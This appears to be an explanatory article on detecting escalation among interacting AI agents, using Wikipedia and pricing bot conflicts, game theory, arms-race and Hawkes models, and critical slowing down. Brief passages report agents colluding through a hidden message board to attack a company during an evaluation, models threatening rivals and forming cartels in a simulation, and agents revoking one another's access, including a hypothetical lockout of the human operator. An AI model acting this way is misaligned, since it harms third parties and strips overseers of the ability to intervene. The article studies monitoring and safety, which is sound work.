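# Detecting escalation between interacting agents before it becomes irreversible

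## What escalation is, and what makes it hard to undo

Escalation is the growth of a conflict as each side responds to the other. It happens between children, between states and, increasingly, between AI agents. An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that takes a series of actions towards a goal, often with tools and without a person approving each step. Several agents whose actions affect one another form a multi-agent system, even if nobody designed them to work together. An escalation trajectory is a sequence of interactions in which hostile acts become more frequent or more severe. The practical problem is to recognise such a trajectory while somebody can still stop it.

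Programs much simpler than today's AI agents already get into loops of this kind. In July 2016, two maintenance bots on Wikipedia began to undo each other's work. AnomieBOT repaired broken references. CyberBot II was supposed to add archive links to references whose web pages had vanished, but a bug made it cut out part of the reference instead. AnomieBOT repaired the damage, CyberBot II cut the reference again, and the cycle repeated. Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, counted 41 reversals in four days on the article about the foreign relations of the Central African Republic, and 396 across 15 articles. The two developers agreed entirely about what their bots should do. After several editors complained, CyberBot II's developer switched it off, fixed the bug and switched it back on.

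Each bot's edit triggered the other's, but the fortieth cut did about as much harm as the first. Loop gain is the factor by which hostility multiplies in one full round of action and response, and for the bots it was roughly 1. When it is above 1, hostility grows with each round. Prices grew this way in 2011, when two booksellers on Amazon let software set their prices for the same out-of-print book about flies. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011), one seller set its price at 99.83% of the other's, while the other set its price at 127% of the first's. Together, the two rules raised the price by about 27% per round. The price reached $23,698,655.93 before a person noticed, which takes about fifty rounds from $135. The sellers weren't hostile to each other, but hostility that grows by a constant factor follows the same arithmetic.

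AI agents can easily collide in this way. Mopathi (2026), writing for software developers, warns that two coding agents working in the same copy of a project can overwrite each other's files.

### The prisoner's dilemma and tit-for-tat

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of why agents harm each other when both would gain from peace. Two players, A and B, each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In the table, A's points come first and B's second.

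| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A scores more by defecting, getting 5 instead of 3 if B cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. The same holds for B. So two players who each reason correctly end up with 1 point each, although both would have scored 3 by cooperating. The numbers are conventional, and others would create the same dilemma if they kept the same order and steady cooperation (3 per round here) still scored higher than taking turns exploiting each other (an average of 2.5).

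When the same two players meet repeatedly, a defection now can make the other player less likely to cooperate later. A player using the tit-for-tat strategy cooperates in the first round, then copies the other player's last move. The player therefore punishes a defection in the next round, and forgives just as quickly once the other player cooperates again. Two tit-for-tat players will keep cooperating as long as neither defects by mistake.

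Suppose two agents are playing tit-for-tat and A defects once by accident. In the next round B defects in reply, while A copies B's earlier cooperation and cooperates. Then A replies to B's defection, and the two go on punishing each other in alternate rounds. If a second accident at the wrong moment makes both defect in the same round, tit-for-tat never returns them to cooperation. Each defection draws exactly one defection in reply, a loop gain of 1, so the conflict neither grows nor dies out.

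### Spirals, eroding norms and retaliation loops

In a tit-for-tat spiral, each side answers the other's last act in kind or more strongly, and the increase can be unintentional. In *Two Eyes for an Eye*, Shergill, Bays and colleagues had six pairs of volunteers take turns pressing on each other's fingers through a motorised lever, each trying to return the force they had just felt. According to the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, quoted on the blog Althouse (2006), they typically pressed about 40 percent harder, so the force nearly doubled with every two presses (1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96). Shergill and colleagues trace the effect to the way the nervous system processes force, and conclude that two children who each insist that the other hit harder are both reporting what they felt. That mechanism doesn't carry over to software, but software agents can probably also escalate without malice if each side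 makes a consistent error in measuring what it receives against what it gives.

Norm erosion is the gradual loss of a shared rule as each violation makes the next more likely. It can happen without conflict between any two particular agents. In GovSim, a test by Piatti and colleagues (2024), a group of language models manages a shared resource, such as the fish in a lake, that survives only if they all limit what they take. Of the fifteen models tested, even the best prevented collapse only 54% of the time. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), such collapses tend to begin when one agent takes too much, after which others take more in response and the depletion speeds up. A monitor designed to detect attacks by one agent on another could miss all of this.

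A retaliation loop is a closed chain of reprisals between two or more agents that sustains itself after the first cause is gone. *Winners don't punish* describes an experiment in which people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and could also give up some of their own payoff to make the other player lose a larger amount. Using this option typically failed to restore cooperation. In some pairs it provoked counter-punishment, and from then on each player had a new injury to answer, regardless of the original defection. But having the option raised the share of cooperative choices from 21.2% to 52.4% in one version of the game and from 43.0% to 59.7% in another. One plausible reading is that the threat of punishment discourages defection, but carrying it out does little to restore cooperation.

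The patterns can overlap. A spiral is defined by growth and can end on its own within minutes, while a retaliation loop is defined by persistence and can continue for years at the same low level.

### Conflict, miscoordination and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems by what the agents want and what people want from them. One kind, miscoordination, is failure among agents that share a goal. To demonstrate it, they trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older language model, on the US rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on the Indian rule of pulling over to the left. Together the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training.

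They define conflict as a failure to cooperate among agents whose goals differ but partly overlap. More exactly, it is any outcome in such a setting that falls short of the Pareto frontier, meaning another outcome would leave at least one agent better off and none worse off. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is the standard example. The definition also covers wars, lawsuits and the emptied lake.

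Collusion is cooperation that people did not want. In August 2026, OpenAI researchers described how their agents had used a hidden message board to coordinate an attack on the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson counts this as collusion among agents that were supposed to work independently.

The subject here is conflict, specifically agents responding to one another's harmful acts. In practice, conflict can be hard to distinguish from miscoordination. The two Wikipedia bots served compatible purposes, so by Hammond and colleagues' scheme their quarrel was closer to miscoordination, but the edit log would show the same back-and-forth either way. The difference matters mostly for the repair. Agents with a common goal have no reason to mislead each other, so it can be enough for one to announce its plan and the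 rest to follow, or for a programmer to add a simple rule. A comment in *instance_lock.rs*, a file in the network software iicp_client, describes two copies of one program that kept invalidating each other's login token and registering again. The developer fixed this with a lock that prevents the second copy from starting. Agents with opposed goals may have good reason to ignore an announcement and to get around a lock.

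Developers cannot simply train the conflict away. Anderson points out that training agents to defer to other agents may make them more willing to collude, while training them against exploitation can make them more aggressive. After Anthropic trained its Claude models to resist adversarial agents, the models threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels in a simulated business competition. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic dropped that training. Since agents that show no open conflict may be colluding, the absence of conflict is weak evidence that all is well.

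### Three senses of "irreversible"

How bad a conflict looks is a poor guide to how hard it is to undo. Eisen recounts in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that the day after the fly book's price peaked, one seller cut its price to $106.23 and the other's software followed to $134.97. The peak price had been more than 100,000 times the new one, yet reversing it did no visible harm. The damage to Wikipedia's references was just as easy to repair, because editors can restore an earlier version of any article.

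The point of no return is the moment after which the available interventions can no longer restore the earlier state. When it comes depends on what "irreversible" means, and people use the word in at least three senses.

Escalation can be hard to undo because the new state sustains itself. This is a form of hysteresis, in which undoing the cause of a change does not undo the change. The two tit-for-tat players are an example. Once both are defecting, they continue without any further mistakes, so preventing mistakes does not help. Restoring cooperation takes a push from outside the strategy, and the push has to be bigger the further the escalation has gone. While the players are still alternating, a single forgone retaliation is enough. Once both defect in every round, one of them has to cooperate twice in a row against its own rule. Here the point of no return is a threshold in the state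 of the system, or tipping point. The agents may cross it without any dramatic event, and it moves if someone finds a stronger push. Some systems recover more and more slowly from small disturbances as they approach such a threshold, a pattern known as critical slowing down, so researchers hope to detect the threshold before it is crossed.

Escalation is also hard to undo when it causes damage that nobody can repair, such as data deleted without a backup or an attack already launched. In a 2025 essay for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva imagine two states that deploy AI agents for cyber offence and cyber defence. The attacking agent learns that more aggressive intrusions get it further, the defending agent learns that striking back protects its network better than passive defence, and the two end up exchanging attacks with physical consequences.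 The scenario is hypothetical, but it shows that a single act can be the point of no return. Ending the conflict afterwards does not restore what that act destroyed. The act may also come early, while overall hostility is still low, so a gradual trend in hostility may not predict it.

In the remaining sense, escalation is irreversible when someone has lost the means to intervene. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents with conflicting goals revoked one another's access to a shared machine, though they later reversed some of the lockouts. If an agent did the same to the human operator's only account, the escalation would become irreversible for the operator at that moment, possibly before any serious harm and while the agents' conflict was still mild enough to settle. It might not be irreversible for everyone, since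 a colleague who has separate access or can cut the power could still intervene.

So a monitor that tracks only how hostile the exchange has become measures, at best, the right thing for the first of these dangers. For the others, it also needs information about which actions are destructive and who still has access to what.

### What a useful warning needs

Lead time is the interval between a warning and the point of no return. It has to be long enough for someone to notice the warning, decide and act, and whether it is depends on how fast the agents act. AnomieBOT and CyberBot II made their 41 reversals on one article at a rate of about one every two hours. Geiger and Halfaker found another pair, Mathbot and FrescoBot, that also undid each other's link formatting 41 times, but over a longer period, from April 2010 to October 2012. An editor who checks once a week has ample time to deal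 with the slow pair but could miss the fast one entirely.

Warnings also have to be right often enough. A true positive is a warning about a real escalation, and a false positive is a warning about something harmless. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that set off a warning, while precision is the share of warnings that are right. The two are easy to confuse, but when escalation is rare, a monitor can have a low false alarm rate and still be wrong in most of its warnings. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 interactions are heading for serious conflict, and a monitor catches 90 of them with a false alarm rate of 5%. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless interactions, so only 90 of its 585 warnings are right, a precision of about 15%.

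Wikipedia's bots are a real example, and a worse one. *Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) treated reversals between bots as a sign of disagreement and reported fights that sometimes lasted years. Geiger and Halfaker looked at what the bots were doing and found that most of it was housekeeping. For instance, one bot puts a notice on an article when an administrator locks it, and another removes the notice when the lock expires. On English Wikipedia, they identified genuine fights in 1.39% of the reversals between bots on articles. They could not classify another 1.07%, and they think they probably missed some fights. Even if every unclassified case were a fight, an alarm that went off at each reversal would have had a precision below 2.5%. Relying on the bots' own edit summaries would not have been safe, because CyberBot II's faulty edits carried the summary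 "Rescuing 1 sources" while they removed the reference.

The third thing a warning needs is an action to take, and how many false alarms are tolerable depends on that action. An intervention point is a place in an escalation where a specific action can still change its course. At a precision of 15%, an operator who acts on every warning intervenes six or seven times for each real escalation caught. That is worthwhile if the action is a ten-minute pause and the escalation would have wiped a database, but not if each intervention shuts down a service that people depend on. Wikipedia uses a mild intervention, in which any administrator can temporarily block a bot that seems to be malfunctioning and lift the block if the suspicion was wrong.

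## Mathematical models of when retaliation dies out or grows

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, served in an ambulance unit during the First World War and began there to describe the causes of war in equations. His model of an arms race has two:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The variables x and y are the arms levels of countries A and B, and dx/dt is the rate at which A's level changes. The term ky is A's reaction to B's arms, with k setting its strength. The term −ax is restraint, which grows with A's own level. Richardson called it fatigue, because a large arsenal exhausts the country that pays for it. The constant g is grievance, a push towards arming that exists whatever B does. In the other equation, l, b and h are the corresponding constants for B. Without grievances, two disarmed countries would stay disarmed. Raine, Burghes and Borrie, in *Arms Races*,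 give Canada and the United States, at peace since 1817, as a likely example.

Richardson never fixed what x and y measure, as Smith (2020) points out in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*. They can be budgets, warships or hostility itself, and hostility is the relevant meaning here. The meaning of restraint is also open. Programs don't tire, so a and b may be close to zero unless a developer adds a spending limit, a rate limit or something similar.

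### The stability condition

Suppose an incident raises A's hostility by one unit and keeps it there. B's hostility then settles l/b units higher, at the new solution of lx − by + h = 0. Each extra unit of hostility from B raises A's resting level by k/a. One full round therefore multiplies the original increase by kl/(ab), the loop gain. Retaliation dies out when the loop gain is below 1, which means the product of the two restraints, ab, exceeds the product of the two reactions, kl.

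Calculus gives the same answer. A disturbance at time t is a sum of terms proportional to e^(λt), where λ solves λ² + (a + b)λ + (ab − kl) = 0. The two solutions are real, with sum −(a + b) and product ab − kl. If ab > kl, both are negative and every disturbance fades. If ab < kl, one is positive and its term grows without limit.

With a = b = 1, k = l = 0.5 and g = h = 1, the loop gain is 0.25 and the model is stable. Both sides settle at a hostility of 2, where reaction (1) and grievance (1) balance restraint (2). If an incident raises both to 10, each side's hostility starts falling at a rate of 4 (0.5 × 10 − 10 + 1 = −4), and the excess over 2 halves about every 1.4 units of time.

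If k and l rise to 1.5 and everything else stays the same, the loop gain becomes 2.25. Starting from zero, both sides reach 3.4 after 2 units of time and 295 after 10, and they keep doubling about every 1.4 units.

The linear model has no hysteresis in either case, meaning that it cannot describe a conflict in which hostility settles at a high level and stays there after its cause has gone. Each equation, set to zero, is a straight line, and two different straight lines cross at most once, so the only possible resting point is x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl), with a matching formula for y. That level can be high when the gain is just below 1 (it is 10 in the example with k = l = 0.9), but it is proportional to the grievances, so hostility halves if both grievances are halved and returns to zero if they are removed. With a gain above 1, hostility never settles.

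### More agents, and slower ones

Smith notes that three countries can be unstable together even though each pair is stable. Testing agents in pairs would miss this instability. Suppose every agent has a restraint of 1 and a reaction of 0.6 to each of the others. Any two of them alone are stable, with a loop gain of 0.36. With all three together, each agent reacts to two opponents, so its total reaction of 1.2 exceeds its restraint and hostility grows.

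Delay can also unsettle a stable pair. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, let each side act on levels that are out of date by a time τ. They prove that a pair with ab > kl stays stable only while

τ < π[(a + b) − √((a + b)² − 4(ab − kl))] / [4(ab − kl)]

This limit corrects one from an earlier analysis by Hill, which was three times as large. For the stable example above, it is about 1.05 units of time. If the lag is longer than that, the two sides take turns overshooting, by more each time. This result assumes that each side's restraint is delayed along with its reaction. If only the reaction lagged, a pair with ab > kl would stay stable however long the lag. For AI agents, then, it probably matters more that each agent's own restraint acts promptly than that the agents respond to each other quickly.

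The model has a mixed record of describing real arms races. Richardson fitted it to the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914, which grew exponentially, as the unstable case predicts. According to Smith, purely domestic pressures in each country, or a shared response to some third country, could produce the same growth. Smith also reports that most surveys found little evidence of stable Richardson equations in later spending data. India and Pakistan seemed to follow them from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time both became nuclear powers. Richardson described the equations as "what people would do if they did not stop to think", which is a serious weakness in a model of governments but much less of one in a model of programs that apply a fixed rule.

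### When the response levels off

Real responses have a ceiling. A government can spend only so much, and an agent can send only so many requests a minute. Liebovitch, Naudot and colleagues (2008), in *Dynamics of two-actor cooperation-competition conflict models*, give each side a response that is roughly proportional at first and then flattens:

dx/dt = −mx + s + c·tanh(y)

and the same for y with x and y exchanged. Here m is restraint, s is a constant push like Richardson's grievance, and c is the strength of the reaction. The function tanh rises with a slope of 1 near zero and levels off at 1 and −1. Let positive values mean hostility and negative values goodwill. When c is smaller than m and there is no outside push, both sides drift back to neutral. When c is larger, neutral becomes unstable and two stable states appear, one of mutual goodwill and one of mutual hostility.

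*Description of the emotional states of communicating people by mathematical model* (Górecka, Foryś and Piotrowska, 2015) shows that this holds for a family of flattening curves. It also shows that a large enough constant push removes the additional resting points. Hysteresis follows from that. For example, with m = 1 and c = 2 for both sides and s = 0, the pair can rest at about −1.9 or +1.9. If the pair starts in goodwill and s rises slowly, as if an outside grievance were building up, the level rises gradually from −1.9 to −0.9. At s = 0.53 the friendly resting point vanishes, and the pair moves to about +2.5. Removing the grievance lowers hostility only to 1.9. To end the conflict, s has to fall to −0.53, a push towards goodwill as strong as the push that started the conflict.

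A linear model cannot behave like this. *Hysteresis and Stabillity* (2020) shows that in systems with one variable, hysteresis of this kind needs at least three resting points, two of them stable. Combining steady decay with a flattening response is also standard outside conflict research. *Memory reshapes stability landscapes* (2026) gives gene expression and lakes overloaded with nutrients as examples.

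A low loop gain means only that the pair will stay near its current state, even if that state is a settled conflict. Near +1.9, the response curve is almost flat, and an extra unit of hostility from one side raises the other's resting level by only about 0.17, so the loop gain is about 0.03. An observer who measured the gain there would see small flare-ups die away and might wrongly conclude that the conflict was ending.

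The model builds on work by the psychologist John Gottman, who recorded 73 married couples in 15-minute conversations and scored each message as positive or negative. But it is unclear how far to trust the model's two stable states, because the second depends on the flattening curve, which Liebovitch and colleagues chose partly to keep the numbers from growing without limit. Jacobo-Villegas, Nava-Sedeño and Obregón-Quintana (2025), in *Asymmetric Outcomes in Two-Actor Conflict Dynamics*, add that the steepness of the response matters as well as its ceiling, so a weak agent that reacts sharply to small provocations can push a pair over the threshold. In their version the two sides can also settle at different levels, so one of them may look fairly moderate in a conflict that neither can leave.

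### Mistakes in repeated play

Tit-for-tat became famous in 1980, when it won political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournament for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Its weakness is that a single mistake sets off endless retaliation between two players who use it. If both players sometimes make mistakes, they cooperate only half the time in the long run, however rare the mistakes are.

When two tit-for-tat players face each other, let p be the share of moves that are cooperative and e the chance that a player makes the opposite of the intended move. Each player intends to cooperate as often as the other just did, so p = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p), and the only solution is p = 1/2. All four combinations of moves become equally common, and with the usual payoffs the average score drops from 3 to 2.25. Making the agents more reliable delays the decline but does not prevent it.

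A generous tit-for-tat player forgives each defection with some probability q. Each defection draws an average of 1 − q defections in reply instead of exactly one, so the retaliation dies out. With q = 1/3, a single mistake leads to three defections on average, including the mistake itself. If players make a mistake on one move in a hundred, about 3% of all moves are defections, compared with 50% under strict tit-for-tat.

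A generous player can be exploited. Suppose the other player defects once on purpose and then goes back to cooperating. The defection earns 5 points instead of 3, a gain of 2. In the next round the generous player retaliates with probability 1 − q, and retaliation loses the exploiter 3 points. The exploiter therefore comes out ahead on average if 2 > 3(1 − q), or q is above one third. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund derived the same limit for these payoffs in 1992. Even within this limit, a generous player does worse than a strict one against somebody who always defects, averaging 0.67 points per round instead of 1 when q is one third. Timmermans (2021), in *Unbeatable cooperative strategies under noise*, finds the same tradeoff across several strategies. The most forgiving ones generally do best when moves go wrong, but they are also easier to exploit.

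Contrition avoids much of this loss. A contrite player who has defected by mistake accepts the other's retaliation and cooperates anyway, so the retaliation ends. The same player still retaliates against deliberate defection. Another strategy, Pavlov, switches moves whenever the last payoff was low. After one mistake, two Pavlov players both defect once and then return to cooperation.

| Strategy of both players | Defections after one mistake, including it | Points per round for an opponent who always defects |
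|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | no end | 1 |
| Generous, q = 1/3 | 3 on average | 2.33 |
| Contrite | 2 | 1 |
| Pavlov | 3 | 3 |

Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared generosity and contrition in tournaments and simulations. Generosity was highly effective among players who had not adapted to errors, but contrition restored cooperation even faster among players who had adapted to them.

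Contrition works, however, only if the agent at fault knows it is at fault. CyberBot II, the Wikipedia bot that removed references, labelled those edits as rescues, so it would never have applied a rule of accepting retaliation after its own mistakes. Generosity doesn't require that knowledge, which is a reason to prefer it where agents keep poor records of what they have done.

### Retaliation as a chain reaction

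The models so far deal in levels or in fixed rounds. Logs usually contain individual acts at irregular times, and for those the natural model is a Hawkes process, which the statistician Alan Hawkes proposed in 1971. In it, every event makes further events more likely for a while. Rizoiu, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Hawkes Processes for Events in Social Media*, write the expected rate of events at time t as

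λ(t) = λ₀(t) + Σ φ(t − Tᵢ)

The background rate λ₀ covers acts that nothing earlier in the record provoked. The sum runs over all past acts, at times Tᵢ, and φ gives the extra rate each still contributes. The area under φ is the branching ratio n, the average number of further hostile acts that one act directly triggers. If each act raises the rate by 3 acts per hour, and this increase decays exponentially with a time constant of 0.3 hours, then n = 3 × 0.3 = 0.9.

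One provocation triggers n acts on average. Each of those triggers n more, which makes n² in the next generation, then n³, and so on. If n is below 1, the expected total, including the provocation, is

1 + n + n² + n³ + … = 1/(1 − n)

| Branching ratio n | Expected total acts from one provocation | Generations until the next one averages under 0.1 acts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 22 |
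| 0.99 | 100 | 230 |

The generous players above are an example, with n = 2/3 and a total of 3. *Field master equation theory of the self-excited Hawkes process* (2020) explains that a branching ratio below 1 is also the share of all events that earlier events triggered, so at n = 0.9, nine acts in ten are responses.

When n, the average number of retaliatory acts that each act triggers, is above 1, a single provocation can set off a chain that never ends. At n = 1.2, about 69% of provocations still die out because the first few acts happen to draw no reply. Several incidents that died out are therefore weak evidence that a system is safe.

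A single number is too coarse to describe more than two agents. *Effects of non-uniform number of actions by Hawkes process on spatial cooperation* (2024) uses a table of branching ratios, which give the average number of acts by one individual that each act by another triggers. For two agents who respond only to each other, the loop gain is the product of their two branching ratios. If each act by A triggers an average of two by B, but each act by B triggers only 0.3 by A, the gain is 0.6 and the exchange dies out even though B reacts strongly.

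Researchers have fitted Hawkes models to several kinds of violence, and *Nonlinear Hawkes Processes* (2013) mentions retaliation between gangs, terrorist attacks in Indonesia and civilian deaths in Iraq. Estimates of the branching ratio vary widely. *Is Gun Violence Contagious?* (2016) puts it at 0.13 for a set of 9,410 shootings, while *Temporal Point Process Modeling of Aggressive Behavior Onset in Psychiatric Inpatient Youths* (2025) reports averages of 0.85 to 0.95 for aggressive episodes among young psychiatric inpatients with autism. Even this narrow range implies anything from 7 to 20 acts per provocation.

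*Assessing the contagiousness of mass shootings with nonparametric Hawkes processes* (2020) estimated that each mass shooting triggers an average of 0.46 further shootings using one dataset and 0.90 using another. At those rates, one shooting leads to a total of about 2 or 10 shootings, counting the first. In the dataset with the lower estimate, 99% of the apparent responses came more than two weeks later. Responses that slow are hard to distinguish from changes in the background rate that have other causes. A Hawkes model also cannot distinguish revenge from imitation or from one person's bad mood, because it uses only the times of events.

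### Two measured gains

The loop gain for the two Amazon booksellers with the book about flies can be calculated without statistics, by multiplying their two pricing ratios. Eisen worked these out as 0.9983 and 1.270589, which gives a gain of 1.2684. The programs completed one round a day, so the price doubled about every three days. Early on, Eisen recorded a price of $3,536,675.57, and eight more rounds at this gain give a figure within $100 of the eventual peak. Anyone who had worked out the two ratios could have forecast the peak price more than a week ahead, but not when a person would step in.

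Eisen also noticed that neither program had a price ceiling, so there was no equivalent of Richardson's restraint. Cutting the price to $106.23 didn't change the gain, and four days later The Scholarly Kitchen found the price at $237.19 and rising again. An intervention that lowers hostility but leaves the agents' rules unchanged may only delay escalation.

Shergill and colleagues measured gain in people with a finger-pressing experiment. Each volunteer was told to match the force they felt, without knowing that the other had the same instruction. The exchange began at 0.25 newtons, and the force rose by an average of 38% per turn, which is a loop gain of about 1.9. After eight turns, the force was 3.2 newtons higher. Escalation was significant in all six pairs.

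They also found a way to reduce the gain. Twelve other volunteers had to reproduce a force on their own finger, either by pressing directly or by moving a joystick that controlled a motor. The volunteers consistently used too much force when pressing directly, but matched it much more accurately with the joystick. Their intentions were the same in both conditions, so the difference came from how they delivered the force. The experiment is small and artificial, and because participants had to answer every press, it can't show how often people let a provocation go.

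### What an observer would have to estimate

Estimating the branching ratio of a Hawkes process requires the times of all hostile acts, and preferably a record of who did what to whom. Rizoiu and colleagues describe the standard method, which searches for the parameter values that make the observed times most probable. They warn that the search can produce wrong values and that acts from before the record began can distort the result.

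Even a perfect record may contain too few acts to show whether retaliation will die out. Suppose an observer knows exactly how many further acts each of N acts triggered, and the average is 0.9. If the counts vary as a Hawkes process implies, the 95% confidence interval for the true ratio is roughly 0.9 ± 2√(0.9/N). After 100 acts, that interval is 0.71 to 1.09, which still includes 1. Ruling out 1 takes about 360 acts, nearly as many as the 396 in the Wikipedia bots' whole dispute. Recognising fast growth takes fewer acts, about 25 if the average is 1.5.

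In repeated play, the observer needs to estimate the probability that one defection provokes another. The log has to record which action was a response to which. Ideally, it also records what each agent intended, because contrition and generosity correct different errors.

Applying Richardson's model requires estimating the ratio of kl to ab from both sides' hostility over time. Smith lists the choices researchers must make to do this, including what to measure, how long a lag to allow and how long to treat the parameters as constant. The results are sensitive to these choices. AI agents are easier to study than countries in this respect, because a developer can run copies of them in a test environment, inject a provocation and compare the outcome with a run that had none. This separates reaction from coincidence, provided the agents behave in the test as they do in use.

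The flattening model requires the most data because its tipping point depends on the shape of the whole response curve, including at levels of hostility the agents have not yet reached. A log of calm interactions contains no data on those levels, so observers may have to rely on an indirect sign, such as slower recovery from small disturbances, which Richardson's model also shows as kl approaches ab.

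## Critical slowing down as a warning signal, and its limits

As two agents approach a tipping point, hostility between them can take longer to return to normal after a small disturbance. This slowing can appear much earlier than a change in the level of hostility, which is a poor warning because it may hardly change before the tipping point.

Critical slowing down is the lengthening of a system's recovery from small disturbances before it shifts to a different state. The level of hostility can be pictured as the position of a ball in a valley, where the slopes stand for everything that pulls hostility back to its usual level. If someone nudges the ball, it rolls back to the bottom. As the valley slowly gets shallower, the ball takes longer to return after each nudge. Eventually the slope on one side disappears and the ball rolls into the next valley.

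*Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, a 2009 review by the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues, popularized the idea. Dakos's 2011 thesis, *Expecting the Unexpected*, which includes the review as a chapter, lists three signs of an approaching tipping point: slower recovery, higher autocorrelation and higher variance. The other two signs result from slower recovery.

### Why slower recovery shows up in a log

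Let x be the distance between current hostility and its usual level. Near that level, the effect of a small shock decays as x(t) = x(0)e^(−rt), where r is the recovery rate. Small shocks, such as a failed request or a rude message, keep happening, so an observer can estimate r without causing one.

Suppose the observer measures x at intervals of Δt. Between measurements, the old deviation decays to a fraction e^(−rΔt) of its size, and new shocks add variation uncorrelated with it. The correlation between consecutive measurements, called the lag-1 autocorrelation, is therefore e^(−rΔt).

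The variance, V, measures how widely x fluctuates. Decay removes variance at a rate of 2rV, because squared deviations shrink twice as fast as deviations. Random shocks of strength s add variance at a rate of s². These rates are equal when V = s²/(2r).

| | r = 1 | r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for a disturbance to halve | 0.7 | 6.9 |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation, with Δt = 1 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| Variance | 0.5s² | 5s² |

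A tenfold drop in the recovery rate raises the variance tenfold. Stronger shocks also raise the variance, but they don't change the autocorrelation, so an observer who sees only the variance rise can't conclude that recovery has slowed.

The recovery rate r falls to zero at a tipping point, as the standard case, the fold bifurcation, shows. In a fold, a stable resting point meets an unstable one and both vanish. Kuehn, Martens and Romero (2018), in *Critical Transitions in Social Network Activity*, give its simplest equation, dx/dt = μ − x², where x is now the state itself and μ is the distance to the tipping point. The stable resting point is at √μ and the unstable one is at −√μ. Close to the stable point, disturbances decay at rate 2√μ, so the recovery rate reaches zero as μ does and the two points meet. Because the rate depends on the square root of μ, it has only halved when the system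 has covered three quarters of the distance to the tipping point.

### Two rivals

Two agents have two things to measure, their total hostility and the difference between them, and only one of these slows down. Take Richardson's arms race equations with the same restraint a and the same reaction k on both sides, and let x and y be each side's deviation from its resting level. Adding the two equations, and then subtracting one from the other, gives

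d(x + y)/dt = −(a − k)(x + y)

d(x − y)/dt = −(a + k)(x − y)

The agents' total hostility recovers at rate a − k, and the difference between their hostility levels recovers at rate a + k. As k rises towards a, where the pair becomes unstable, the total recovers more slowly and the difference recovers faster. The total recovers slowly because when both agents are unusually hostile, each sustains the other's hostility. The difference shrinks quickly because when only one agent is unusually hostile, it receives less hostility than it sends and calms down, while the other becomes more hostile in response.

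With a = 1, Δt = 1 and independent shocks of equal strength to each agent, the figures are:

| | k = 0.5 | k = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Autocorrelation of the total | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Autocorrelation of the difference | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Variance of the total | 2s² | 10s² |
| Variance of the difference | 0.67s² | 0.53s² |

A monitor that tracks which agent is attacking the other more would therefore show slightly less fluctuation as the pair approached runaway escalation. Tracking a single agent's hostility works better. Its variance rises about fourfold in this example, because it equals half the pair's total hostility plus or minus half the difference between the two agents.

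The shocks also have to change the agents' total hostility. If every shock made one agent more hostile and the other equally less so, the total would never move, and its slower recovery could not be observed. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) describes a similar case from ecology, a simulated population of juveniles, adults and predators. When random shocks hit the juveniles, warning signs appeared, but only in the juvenile counts. Applying the same shocks to all three groups produced no warning signs.

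The signal can come late in the flattening model, in which a friendly pair can tip into lasting hostility. With a restraint of 1 and a reaction strength of 2, the pair tips when an outside push towards hostility reaches about 0.533. The total recovers at a rate of 0.83 with no push and 0.69 at a push of 0.25, so recovery has slowed by only 17% when the push is nearly halfway to the threshold. The rate then falls to 0.29 at a push of 0.5 and 0.09 at 0.53.

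### Looking for the signal in data

Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016) applied the usual four-step procedure to stock market crashes in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical*, and their settings show what it involves.

1. **Remove the trend.** In a steadily rising series, neighbouring values resemble each other even if recovery is instant. Guttal and colleagues took about 1,000 trading days before each crash, stopping at the market's peak, and subtracted a smoothed version of the series.
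2. **Use a rolling window.** They calculated variance and autocorrelation over 500 days at a time, moving the window forward to get a series of estimates.
3. **Measure the trend in those estimates.** Kendall's tau compares every pair of estimates. It is the number of pairs in which the later value is higher, minus the number in which it is lower, divided by the number of pairs. A tau of 1 means a constant rise, and −1 a constant fall.
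4. **Compare with surrogate data.** These are artificial series that share some properties of the original but contain no approaching transition. If many of them produce an equally high tau, the trend may be chance.

The last step matters because neighbouring windows share nearly all their data, so their estimates drift together and a high tau can easily arise by chance. Shuffling the measurements is another check. *Anticipating the direction of symptom progression using critical slowing down*, a study of psychiatric symptoms, used shuffling to test whether apparent slowing persisted when the data were in random order.

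The results can depend on settings such as the window length and how the trend is removed. For AI agents, someone must also decide what counts as a hostile act and how to add up acts of different severity.

### Evidence from yeast and a lake

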